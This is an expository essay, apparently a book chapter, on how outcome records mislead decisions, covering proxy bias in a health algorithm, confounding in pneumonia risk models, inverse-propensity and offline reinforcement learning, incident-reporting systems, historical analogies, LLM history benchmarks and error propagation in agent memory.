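An outcome record can be complete and still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, including help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find people with the greatest health needs, but databases don't record need directly, so it predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. Cost served as a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters.

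The researchers obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their diagnoses, test results and bills. The program did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

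When the researchers compared illness instead of cost, they found that Black patients at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while White patients at that score had 3.8. Black patients also generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and doctors' own biases. Because Black patients had received less care for the same illness, a model that predicted spending correctly would rate them as less needy than equally sick White patients.

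The model already predicted its target well, so more data or a better algorithm would not have helped, but changing the target did. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes, and compared the 3% of patients each one ranked highest. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of those patients were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The patients picked by the chronic-condition model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for those picked by the cost model, which is a drawback if costs are what matters.

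In another calculation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but their choices corrected only a small part of the gap.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works. A new target that combined predicted cost with predicted illness removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure. The researchers could find the fault only because the records included diagnoses and blood tests, since the program would have appeared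 to work if the health system had kept only bills.

Cost was an understandable choice because sick people do cost more on average, insurers record bills precisely, and an industry evaluation of ten such programs used cost to judge their accuracy. Arrests can seem an equally natural proxy for crime, and crime forecasts often rely on them, but arrests also depend on where police patrol. Missed court dates have the advantage that the court itself records them, whoever the defendant is.

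### When good care hides the danger

A record can also show the correct outcome and still suggest the wrong decision, because it mixes the effect of a patient's condition with the effect of the treatment that condition led to. Statisticians call this confounding. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home.

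One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The data supported this rule because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule would have kept asthmatics at home, where they were in much greater danger. The hospital needed to know the risk for asthmatics who were not admitted, but the model had learned the risk for those who received intensive care.

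The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way. The researchers knew how to deal with asthma, for example by leaving it out of the data, but they worried about similar patterns they had not found. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might treat pregnancy as protective against pneumonia. They decided the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler, less accurate model.

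Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients. Their model adds up a score for each fact about a patient, plus scores for a few pairs of facts, and displays each as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than several models that are harder to read. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could now see the graph and delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

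This safeguard works only if the person inspecting the model can recognize when the data is misleading. The asthma rule stood out because every doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. If doctors in the 1950s had inspected a model of infant deaths that showed front-sleeping to be dangerous, they might have mistaken the true finding for an error and removed it. Inspecting a model shows where it differs from what people believe, but someone still has to find out which is wrong.

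### Estimating a policy that nobody has followed

To work out what would happen under a different treatment, we have to compare the treatments in the record. Suppose 100 similar patients had the same illness. Doctors gave 80 of them drug A, and 40 recovered. They gave the other 20 drug B, and 12 recovered. How many would have recovered if everyone had received B?

One way to answer is to let each patient stand in for similar patients who received something else. A patient whose treatment was rare has to stand in for many, so each recovery counts for one divided by the probability of the treatment. This is inverse-propensity estimation, "propensity" being that probability:

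estimated recovery rate under a = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ ÷ P(a | xᵢ), summed over the patients who received a

Here n is the total number of patients, Yᵢ is 1 if patient i recovered and 0 otherwise, and P(a | xᵢ) is the probability that a patient with characteristics xᵢ received treatment a.

The probability of receiving A was 80 in 100, so each recovery on A counts as 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The 40 recoveries on A therefore count as 50, which gives an estimated recovery rate of 50% if everyone had received A. The probability of receiving B was 20 in 100, so each recovery on B counts as 5, and the 12 recoveries give an estimate of 60%. Of the 100 patients, 52 actually recovered, so the calculation suggests that eight more would have recovered if everyone had received B. A model that imitated the doctors' most common choice would have given everyone A. The estimate for B is uncertain, however, because only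 20 patients received it, and one more or one fewer recovery would change the estimate by five percentage points.

The patients may also have been less similar than they seemed. Suppose 30 of them had mild cases and 70 had severe ones. Doctors could see the difference and tended to reserve B for mild cases, but they didn't record the severity.

| | Received A | Recovered on A | Received B | Recovered on B |
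|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Severe | 60 | 21 (35%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| All | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |

A is now better for both mild and severe cases. B looked better overall only because half its patients were mild cases, compared with a quarter of A's. If someone had recorded severity, the formula could have used it. Mild patients had a 2/3 probability of receiving A, so their 19 recoveries count as 19 × 1.5, or 28.5. Severe patients had a 6/7 probability, so their 21 recoveries count as 21 × 7/6, or 24.5. Together they give an estimated recovery rate of 53% for A. The same calculation for B is 9 × 3 plus 3 × 7, which gives 48%. This reverses the ranking, which no calculation on the original data could have done because severity was not recorded.

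If no doctor had ever given B, there would be no recoveries on B to count, and the formula would divide by zero. With a single patient on B, the estimate would be either 0% or 100%. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, this kind of weighting requires that the data contain whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of person had some chance of receiving each option. They consider the second condition rarely reasonable to assume where past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, because experts all make the same decision in easy cases.

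### Learning a course of treatment from old charts

Many decisions come in sequences. When sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, causes blood pressure to collapse (septic shock), intensive care doctors keep adjusting fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each dose affects the patient's condition at the next decision. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that lead to good results over such a sequence, usually by having it try actions and learn from the results. Offline reinforcement learning uses only an existing record, so the system can be trained without experimenting on patients.

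The system estimates a value for each action in each situation. In its commonest form, the rule is

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a when the patient is in state s. The reward r might be given only at the end of the stay, for survival. After each action the patient moves to a new state s′, and the formula adds the value of the best action available there. The factor γ, at or just below 1, sets how much later rewards count. By working back from the end of each patient's stay, the system can credit an early dose for a recovery days later. It can also combine one doctor's good early decisions with another's good later ones into a course of treatment that no patient in the record received.

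Choosing the action with the highest estimated value is risky when some estimates rest on very few cases. Suppose 1,000 patients in a certain state received a common dose and 600 survived, while four received a very unusual dose and all four survived. The recorded survival rate is 100% for the unusual dose and 60% for the common one. Among hundreds of combinations of state and dose, some rare ones will look excellent by luck, and a system that searches for the maximum will find them. The error then spreads, because the inflated value is used to calculate the value of every earlier state. A system learning to play a game would try an overrated move, lose and lower its estimate, but an offline system can't correct its estimate this way because it never tries the dose.

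Designers therefore limit how readily offline systems choose actions that the record barely covers. Some systems may choose only among actions that doctors took reasonably often. Others subtract a penalty from each action's score, and the penalty grows as the number of cases shrinks. With a penalty of 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of cases, the unusual dose's score falls from 1.00 to 0.50 and the common dose's from 0.60 to about 0.57, so the system chooses the common dose. This protects patients from treatments that did well by chance, but it also keeps the system close to past practice. If the unusual dose really is better, the system will keep rejecting it until doctors try it more often.

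The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, a research system published in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis patients every four hours. Its developers estimated that its policy would do better on average than the doctors' actual treatment. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

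That second finding is weaker than it sounds, because doctors give extreme doses mainly to patients who are doing badly. A system that recommends moderate doses will therefore tend to agree with the treatment of patients who were likely to survive anyway. This is the same problem as the hidden severity in the example of drugs A and B. Critics raised it and also questioned how well anyone could estimate the policy's value from old charts. Inverse-propensity weights multiply over a sequence. If doctors had a 50% chance of giving the recommended dose at each of ten steps, only about one patient in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰) would have followed the whole course. A database of 10,000 patients would contain about ten such patients, and the estimate of the whole policy's value would depend on their outcomes.

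Later work has focused on narrower decisions. The OVISS study, published in 2025, used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who were already receiving another vasopressor. The learned rule started vasopressin earlier and in more patients than doctors did. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment matched the rule were less likely to die in hospital. Far more patients' treatment will match a rule about one timing decision than a rule that sets a long series of exact doses, which leaves more cases to compare. The difference in deaths could still reflect something doctors saw at the bedside that the charts omit, and only a trial that assigns the timing at random could rule that out.

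### A system that makes its own outcomes

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, shows what a program can do without these limits. Its predecessor had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules, started with random moves, and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

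DeepMind also trained a network to imitate the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it won less often. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered opening sequences that players had developed over centuries, and later dropped some of them for its own variations. It could not have learned to do this from records of human games, because it had to play the alternatives to find out that they were better.

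Go has none of these defects of outcome records in courts and hospitals. A program can safely try moves that nobody has played, so their outcomes don't stay hidden for long. Winning is the actual goal, and the rules define it exactly. The board shows everything that matters to the position, so no unrecorded factor, such as the severity of a patient's illness, can distort a comparison. If a promising move worked only by luck, its results in later games will show that.

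A hospital can't replay a patient's treatment with a different dose. It could let a system practise on a simulated patient, but it would have to base much of the simulation on the same charts. The simulated patient's response to doses that doctors never gave would be a guess. Five million rounds of practice would make the system very good at treating patients who respond that way, whether or not real patients do.

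## Finding the past case that matters now

A doctor about to send a patient home may learn more from one similar case that ended badly than from a policy based on thousands of charts. The doctor can read the old case, see what went wrong and judge whether it could happen again. Retrieval systems are designed to find such cases. AI agents can also search records of their own past runs, but in the systems described here a person reads the results and decides.

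### How a system finds similar cases

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. When someone submits a new report, such as a news article, an editor has to work out which incident it describes. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for the matching incident on the editor's behalf.

The program starts by encoding the report. It joins the title and the text, removes clutter such as emojis and very common words, and passes the rest to a small language model, which turns it into a list of several hundred numbers. Training has adjusted this model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program encodes every known incident in the same way. It then compares the new report's list, a, with each incident's list, b, using a measure called cosine similarity:

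similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the numbers in the two lists are in the same proportions, and 0 if the lists have nothing in common. The program then ranks the incidents by similarity and shows the editor the top few.

The data covered 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. In a test on 475 reports, the new program ranked the right incident among its top three 98.2% of the time. A standard method that looks for shared words did so 58.4% of the time. The new program's rate fell to 77.2% when it had only titles without descriptions.

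Matching reports to incidents is easier than finding a past mistake that is relevant to a new decision. In the paper's example, two news stories describe the same accident, in which a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. Someone designing a new warehouse would need to find accidents with the same underlying weakness, perhaps involving a different machine in another industry. Every report in the test also had a matching incident, so the program was never tested on a case with no relevant incident in the database. Russo and colleagues warn that searching by text similarity may miss causes the reports do not state.

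### Why similar cases can have different causes

In his essay for The Conversation, Sandberg imagines an AI system searching for a pattern in someone's failed dates. It may find that they all involved dinner, although dinner was never the problem. It may also pick out the tulips on the table, which were a coincidence.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the last date failed because one person kept checking a phone. Three numbers describe each date, for dinner, tulips and phone-checking, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The failed date is (1, 1, 1). A dinner with tulips and no phones is (1, 1, 0), and its similarity to the failed date is 2 ÷ (√3 × √2), or about 0.82. A walk with someone who keeps checking a phone is (0, 0, 1), and its similarity is 1 ÷ (√3 × 1), or about 0.58. The system ranks the harmless dinner above the walk that repeats the mistake because it gives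 all shared features equal weight, whether or not they caused the failure.

Developers can change what counts as similar by training the encoder on pairs of cases that people have already matched. Russo and colleagues did this with reports paired with the incidents they described. To match cases by cause, someone would first have to label the causes. That is impossible when the record omits them, as in the plumber's invoice that reads only "burst pipe replaced".

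Historians have had the same problem. MIT Technology Review's *How AI is helping historians better understand our past* reports that Johannes Preiser-Kapeller, a scholar of Byzantium, used an algorithm to extract social networks from documents. The algorithm could not distinguish people who shared a tax roll from people who shared a marriage certificate, and he found the resulting network useless for explaining anything.

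*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) describes a drone maker that is considering keeping its drones and charging customers for each hour of flight. Rolls-Royce, which charges airlines for each hour a jet engine runs, is a closer match than printer makers, which managers may think of because they also earn a steady income after selling a durable machine. The drone maker would have to pay for its own spare parts, and Rolls-Royce also bears the cost of breakdowns, whereas a printer maker profits from selling ink.

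Their experiment tested whether people and GPT-4, as of September 2024, could choose between two analogies. Everyone read two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour with several weak beams of radiation from different directions. In the other, sailors praise dolphins for pushing them to shore. Dolphins push swimmers in all directions, but those pushed out to sea did not survive to describe it. Each participant then had to solve one of two problems. One was about a factory that no single transport route could supply, which called for the logic of the radiation story. The other was about a training course that impressed the volunteers who finished it but failed when the company made everyone take it, which called for the logic of the dolphin story.

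After a hint that one of the stories might help, GPT-4 named the right story in all 30 runs, but it also named the wrong one in 29. The 92 people who got the hint named the right story 30 times and the wrong one 12 times. GPT-4 had perfect recall (it missed no relevant case) but only 51% precision (the share of its matches that were right). People had 33% recall and 71% precision. GPT-4 did poorly before the hint, which matters for a system that is supposed to remind people of things unprompted. It never named either story, though it had just read both, while 16 of 107 people named the right one.

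The researchers acknowledge that the hint may have encouraged GPT-4 to use every story available. Naming an irrelevant story did no visible harm to its answers, which followed the right logic in all 30 runs after the hint, compared with 21 of the 92 people's answers. The extra matches would matter more if a person had to read and check them. Puranam and colleagues suggest that AI should propose analogies and people should screen them, but they did not test this. Their participants missed two-thirds of the right matches, although judging a proposed match may be easier than finding one.

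### The cost of false warnings

A system that ranks past cases by similarity needs a threshold above which it interrupts the user with a warning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions would repeat an old mistake. A loose threshold might catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the other 990, while a strict one might catch 60% and wrongly flag 1%.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 9 | 6 |
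| Mistakes missed | 1 | 4 |
| False warnings | 99 | about 10 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 8% | 38% |

At the loose setting, 11 out of 12 warnings are false, even though the system classifies 90% of both kinds of decision correctly. Harmless decisions are so common that a 10% error rate among them produces more warnings than all the real mistakes. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions would repeat a mistake, the same setting would give 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones. An organisation can therefore reduce the share of false warnings by running the system only on decisions where past mistakes are often repeated.

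The better setting depends on how much harm a repeated mistake does. The loose setting produces about 92 more warnings than the strict one and catches three more mistakes, or one for about every 31 extra warnings. If checking a warning takes an hour, the loose setting is better when preventing a repeated mistake is worth more than about 31 hours of work. Preventing a missed fracture could easily be worth that much, unlike preventing a dull dinner. This assumes that people check every warning equally carefully, but they may start to ignore warnings after seeing many false ones.

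Sandberg calls this trade-off a fundamental problem that also applies to human advisors, though he gives no figures. A cautious advisor gives too many false warnings, while an optimistic one misses risks. People trust an advisor who knows what they want and is about as cautious as they are. Sandberg thinks such an advisor is hard to find among people and harder to find among AI systems.

He is right that changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, but better evidence can reduce the total number of errors by helping the system tell the two kinds of decision apart. If a second check on causes removed nine out of ten false warnings from the loose setting and kept all the correct ones, it would leave 9 correct warnings and about 10 false ones. A hospital could also use a loose setting for fatal mistakes and a strict one for minor ones, such as wasting paper.

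### Institutions that collect mistakes

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly avoided hitting a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so that such warnings would reach more people. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics voluntarily report unsafe events, most of which hurt nobody. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes their names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. Analysts read the reports, send alerts to whoever can fix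 a hazard, and publish a newsletter and a searchable database. *Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing* (2025) states that the main purpose of aviation reporting is to prevent similar events rather than to assign blame.

The AI Incident Database follows this model. Its founder, Sean McGregor, wanted it to help people "discover and learn from the mistakes of the past", according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which names product managers, risk officers and engineers as the main intended users. But its reports come mostly from news and trade media, so it rarely has the account of someone who was there. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect far more detailed data on their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse it unless the company shares it. Some rules are starting to require more disclosure.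 A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers committed its signatories to reporting the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause.

It is hard to show that either system has reduced repetition. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but over the same period airliners gained better engines and devices that warn crews of mountains and other aircraft, and pilots' training improved. The number of ASRS reports is not a reliable measure either, because reporting is voluntary and a rise may mean only that more people trust the system. Counts of AI incidents also depend on what journalists cover, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of such data.

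The way a database selects its entries can also distort the count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to pick out incidents from other content. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that the monitor's filter also lets through stories about general patterns or possible weaknesses rather than separate incidents. Better evidence would come from following one hazard at a time, counting how often it occurred per flight before and after an alert, and comparing it with similar hazards that had prompted no alert.

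Software can already sort these reports roughly. *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025) describes models trained on 27,000 reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board to identify the phase of flight in which an event happened, such as take-off or landing. The models, which were simpler than today's large language models, were right just over 68% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven phases. These labels would help an analyst narrow a search, though nearly a third of them would be wrong.

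Even correct labels would not explain an accident. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) notes that categorizing a report does not recover the relationships between the events in it, including their direction. One crew might switch off the autopilot because a sensor failed, while another might misread a sensor because they were busy with the autopilot. Both reports could be labeled "autopilot" and "sensor", but a designer would learn different lessons from them.

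*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used votes by three large language models to classify 6,639 incidents, mostly about computer security. The models could choose among 20 kinds of weakness or mark an incident as out of scope. The study treats its results for social harms as less reliable than those for security. Its data on social harms included 342 incidents written up like news stories. The three models may also have agreed because they share errors. The categories also limit what a search can find. The study counts a biased hiring tool as out of scope, so a search for past recruitment mistakes that used only its 20 categories would miss cases like Amazon's.

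### Historical analogies in government

Governments often search for past cases without software. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May recommend that officials separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. When someone suggests a historical parallel, officials should list how the two situations are alike and how they differ before they discuss what to do.

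One of the book's cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a young soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some vaccinated people developed a paralysing nerve disorder. A list of likenesses to 1918 would have included a seemingly related virus and a healthy young victim. The differences would have included the lack of any known spread beyond the base, and antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu. Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new evidence would change the decision, as Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, did at the time.

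Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how such comparisons influenced the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Khong argues that analogies helped officials define the situation, judge what was at stake and choose a response. Analogies also helped them estimate whether each option would succeed, whether it was morally right and how dangerous it was. The most influential analogy was the Korean War. It suggested that American troops could stop a communist north from taking over the south, but that going too far could bring China into the war. Khong uses this to explain why President Johnson sent troops and bombed North Vietnam gradually, instead of withdrawing or attacking with full force.

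Sceptics argue that leaders choose a policy first, then find an analogy to justify it. Khong answers that officials used the same analogies in private, and that the Korean analogy explains why they rejected particular options. This makes it harder to dismiss the analogies as public relations, though officials may still have found Korea convincing because they already wanted to intervene.

The debate over Vietnam also shows a limit of listing differences, since two officials each found real differences but only in the comparison he wanted to reject. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the war, wrote a memorandum in 1964 explaining how Vietnam differed from Korea, where the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable local government to support. He thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. The following year, the national security adviser, McGeorge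 Bundy, sent Johnson a memorandum on how the American position differed from the French one.

A retrieval system could have found both Korea and the French defeat and listed how each differed from the situation at hand, which would have made it harder to examine only one of them. Someone would still have had to judge which differences affected the likely result.

### How much history language models know

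A system that compares past cases needs to know what happened in them. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (2024), tested seven models on roughly 36,000 facts about 600 past societies. A question might ask whether a certain society had writing. The model had to choose between present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" meant that historians had drawn the conclusion from indirect evidence.

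The models scored between 33.6% and 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. Uncertainty about the type of evidence explains only part of the low scores. When the models only had to choose between "present" and "absent", the best score was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models did worse on recent centuries than on ancient ones, and the more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but no experts took the test. The models are also old now, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists the benchmark's saturation status as unknown, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

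Models' scores on history questions depend heavily on the kind of test. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that scores dropped sharply when models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Scores also fell when the questions moved from Western to global history, and when the models could not have seen the questions during training. Suitable tools can help. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (2026) set 414 questions involving sources in 29 languages. GPT-4o answered 18.6% correctly on its own and 28.5% with software for reading, translating and searching historical documents.

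*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about China's imperial civil service examinations. Historians wrote 10,891 marking criteria, and another language model did the marking. On the three main kinds of task, the best model earned 28% of the available points and half the models earned less than 15%. Almost all were especially weak at bringing together different viewpoints, where the best met only 23% of the criteria. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to resolve conflicting records, though only 97 of the criteria covered that skill.

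Gao and colleagues also tested about 20 history professors and doctoral students, because low marks under such detailed criteria do not show how the models compare with people. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning and on essays in the style of the old examinations, but explained terms and stated facts far less well than historians who could consult books. A model could therefore write a persuasive comparison of two crises and get the details of both wrong.

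Retrieving documents did not reliably fix this. The commercial models averaged 20.2 points with retrieved documents, and 23.8 with no documents and a prompt that asked for professional work. Gao and colleagues blame the collections searched, which lacked good ancient sources and often returned irrelevant fragments. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, did better with the documents.

The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary models on history. Gao and colleagues' results allow a small comparison, in which reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 11.1 to 14.1 but barely changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

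Some historians who use the models in their own work are more impressed. Dan Cohen, a historian who writes about technology, says that recent models match a first-year doctoral student in some areas and are better than most doctoral students at translating and transcribing documents. He is judging from experience rather than a controlled test, but these tasks matter for retrieval, since a system cannot find a handwritten record until someone or something has transcribed it.

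Judging an old decision fairly also requires knowing what people believed at the time. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting modern models to write as people of the past did not produce convincing results. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 could not introduce later ideas, but its text was less fluent and coherent than the authentic sources.

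A model may give two officials different accounts of the same past event if they ask about it in different ways. *Preserving Historical Truth* (2026) tested several medium-sized models on 500 contested events in 45 countries, using 11 kinds of prompt for each event. The rate of distorted accounts varied with the model, the country and the kind of prompt.

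## AI agents that reuse their own past experience

The retrieval systems described so far search records that people made, but an AI agent can also keep records of its own work. Agent memory is a store outside the model that holds past tasks, what the agent did and sometimes the results. The model's parameters stay the same, so the agent can learn from experience only through this store.

When a task arrives, the software searches the store for the most similar past tasks, usually with the kind of similarity score used to match incident reports. It shows the model the records of those tasks as examples, and the model attempts the new task. The software then stores the steps the agent took and what it observed, where a later search may find them.

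Reusing stored experience can keep an agent from repeating a mistake. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) describes an agent that had to buy Apple shares and, with no stored experience, made up the price. When it had past experience to draw on, it looked up the current price first. But if nobody notices an invented price, that run can also be stored as an example to follow.

Researchers can study this cycle more closely in agents than in a court or a hospital. They can give two agents the same memory and tasks, change the rule about what to store for one of them, and count the errors each makes. Some of the results should apply to human records, because a clerk who copies an old file passes on its mistakes much as an agent does. But one model writes nearly everything in an agent's memory, so the entries probably share the same errors, whereas a hospital's notes come from many doctors who may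 disagree. The agents in these tests also have no patients or colleagues who might point out a mistake. Researchers also have an answer key for the tasks, which a court lacks for the defendants it jailed. These differences make the tests a poor guide to how fast errors build up in an institution.

### Choosing which runs to store

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, another plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and the third identifies attacks on a network of connected devices. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and attempted 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four storage rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks done correctly, which for the driving agent means planning a path close enough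 to the correct one.

| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting examples and add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store runs that pass an automatic filter | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store runs that pass a strict filter | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The health-records and driving agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The health-records agent got most of its tasks wrong, so most of the answers it stored were wrong.

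The automatic filter relied on a language model's judgement. For the health-records agent, it accepted any run the model signalled it had finished. It admitted about 1,780 runs, but the agent got only about 750 tasks right, so more than half the added runs were wrong. Accuracy was still nearly double that with the fixed memory, probably because the store now also held correct runs on tasks much more similar to the new ones. For the driving agent, the automatic filter led to worse results than adding no runs.

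For the strict filter, Xiong and colleagues simulated a human reviewer by comparing each run with the known correct answer. The 38.9% is therefore what the agent could achieve with a reviewer who never made a mistake. A real reviewer who shared one of the agent's misconceptions would approve the runs that contained it.

### Copying similar runs

Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output, which they call the experience-following property. For the health-records agent, they measured it with software that detects plagiarised code. The pattern also appeared with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

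A further test on the driving agent gives better evidence. The agent retrieved the same examples, but the researchers replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. It performed better with the correct paths from the start, and the gap widened over more tasks when the agent stored everything or used the automatic filter. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. The agent retrieves a bad run, imitates it and stores the result, which can then mislead it on another task. With the strict filter, the gap gradually closed. In a separate test, adding random errors to the starting examples made performance drop quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new.

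Some stored runs look relevant but don't help, a problem that Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. They tried to remove such runs by checking how well the agent did when it used them. Under the strict version for health records, the software deleted a run if the agent had retrieved it at least about five times and had succeeded no more than 70% of the time. For example, it would delete a run that the agent had used as an example for ten tasks if only six of them succeeded.

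With the strict judge, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Also deleting rarely used runs cut the health-records store from about 1,000 runs to 248 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 42.9%. With the automatic judge, deletion reduced accuracy from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks, the latter well below the agent's accuracy with its starting examples alone. An inaccurate judge will add bad runs to the store and later delete good ones.

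### Learning lessons from failed runs

A failed run is a bad example to copy, but it can be a useful warning. Many newer systems therefore store lessons, short pieces of advice that a model writes after reading a run. *ReasoningBank* (2025) draws lessons from both successes and failures, and the agent judges whether each run succeeded without seeing the correct answers.

*Routed Continual Learning* (2026) describes one version of this procedure. The model reads the request and its own run, then labels the attempt a success or a failure. That label determines which of two fixed instructions it gets for writing lessons. The instruction for successes states that the run shows how an agent accomplished the task, so a model that mislabels a failed attempt as a success will therefore be prompted to explain why its mistake worked.

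Even a correct verdict does not show which action caused the result. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. An agent's memory contained a rule that a task involving a lamp was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The run that the rule came from contradicted it, but the agent saw only the rule, followed it, and failed a task it could do without any memory.

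Lee and colleagues measured how often memory turned failures into successes and successes into failures, since an average can hide the latter. Across eight sets of tasks, ReasoningBank raised the average score from 79.5 to 81.7 but did slightly worse than no memory on four of them. The researchers also examined 355 failures, under five memory systems, on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures, the item was wrong. In most of the others traced to memory, the agent had misused a sound item or applied it where it didn't fit. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 48%. Some such failures are expected because agents vary between attempts. When the agent tried again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved.

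Lee and colleagues compared lessons from failed and successful runs on two benchmarks. Lessons from failures alone helped more than lessons from successes alone, and using both helped most. But with only the lessons from failures, the agent failed more than 9% of the tasks it had usually solved without memory, a higher rate than with the other lessons.

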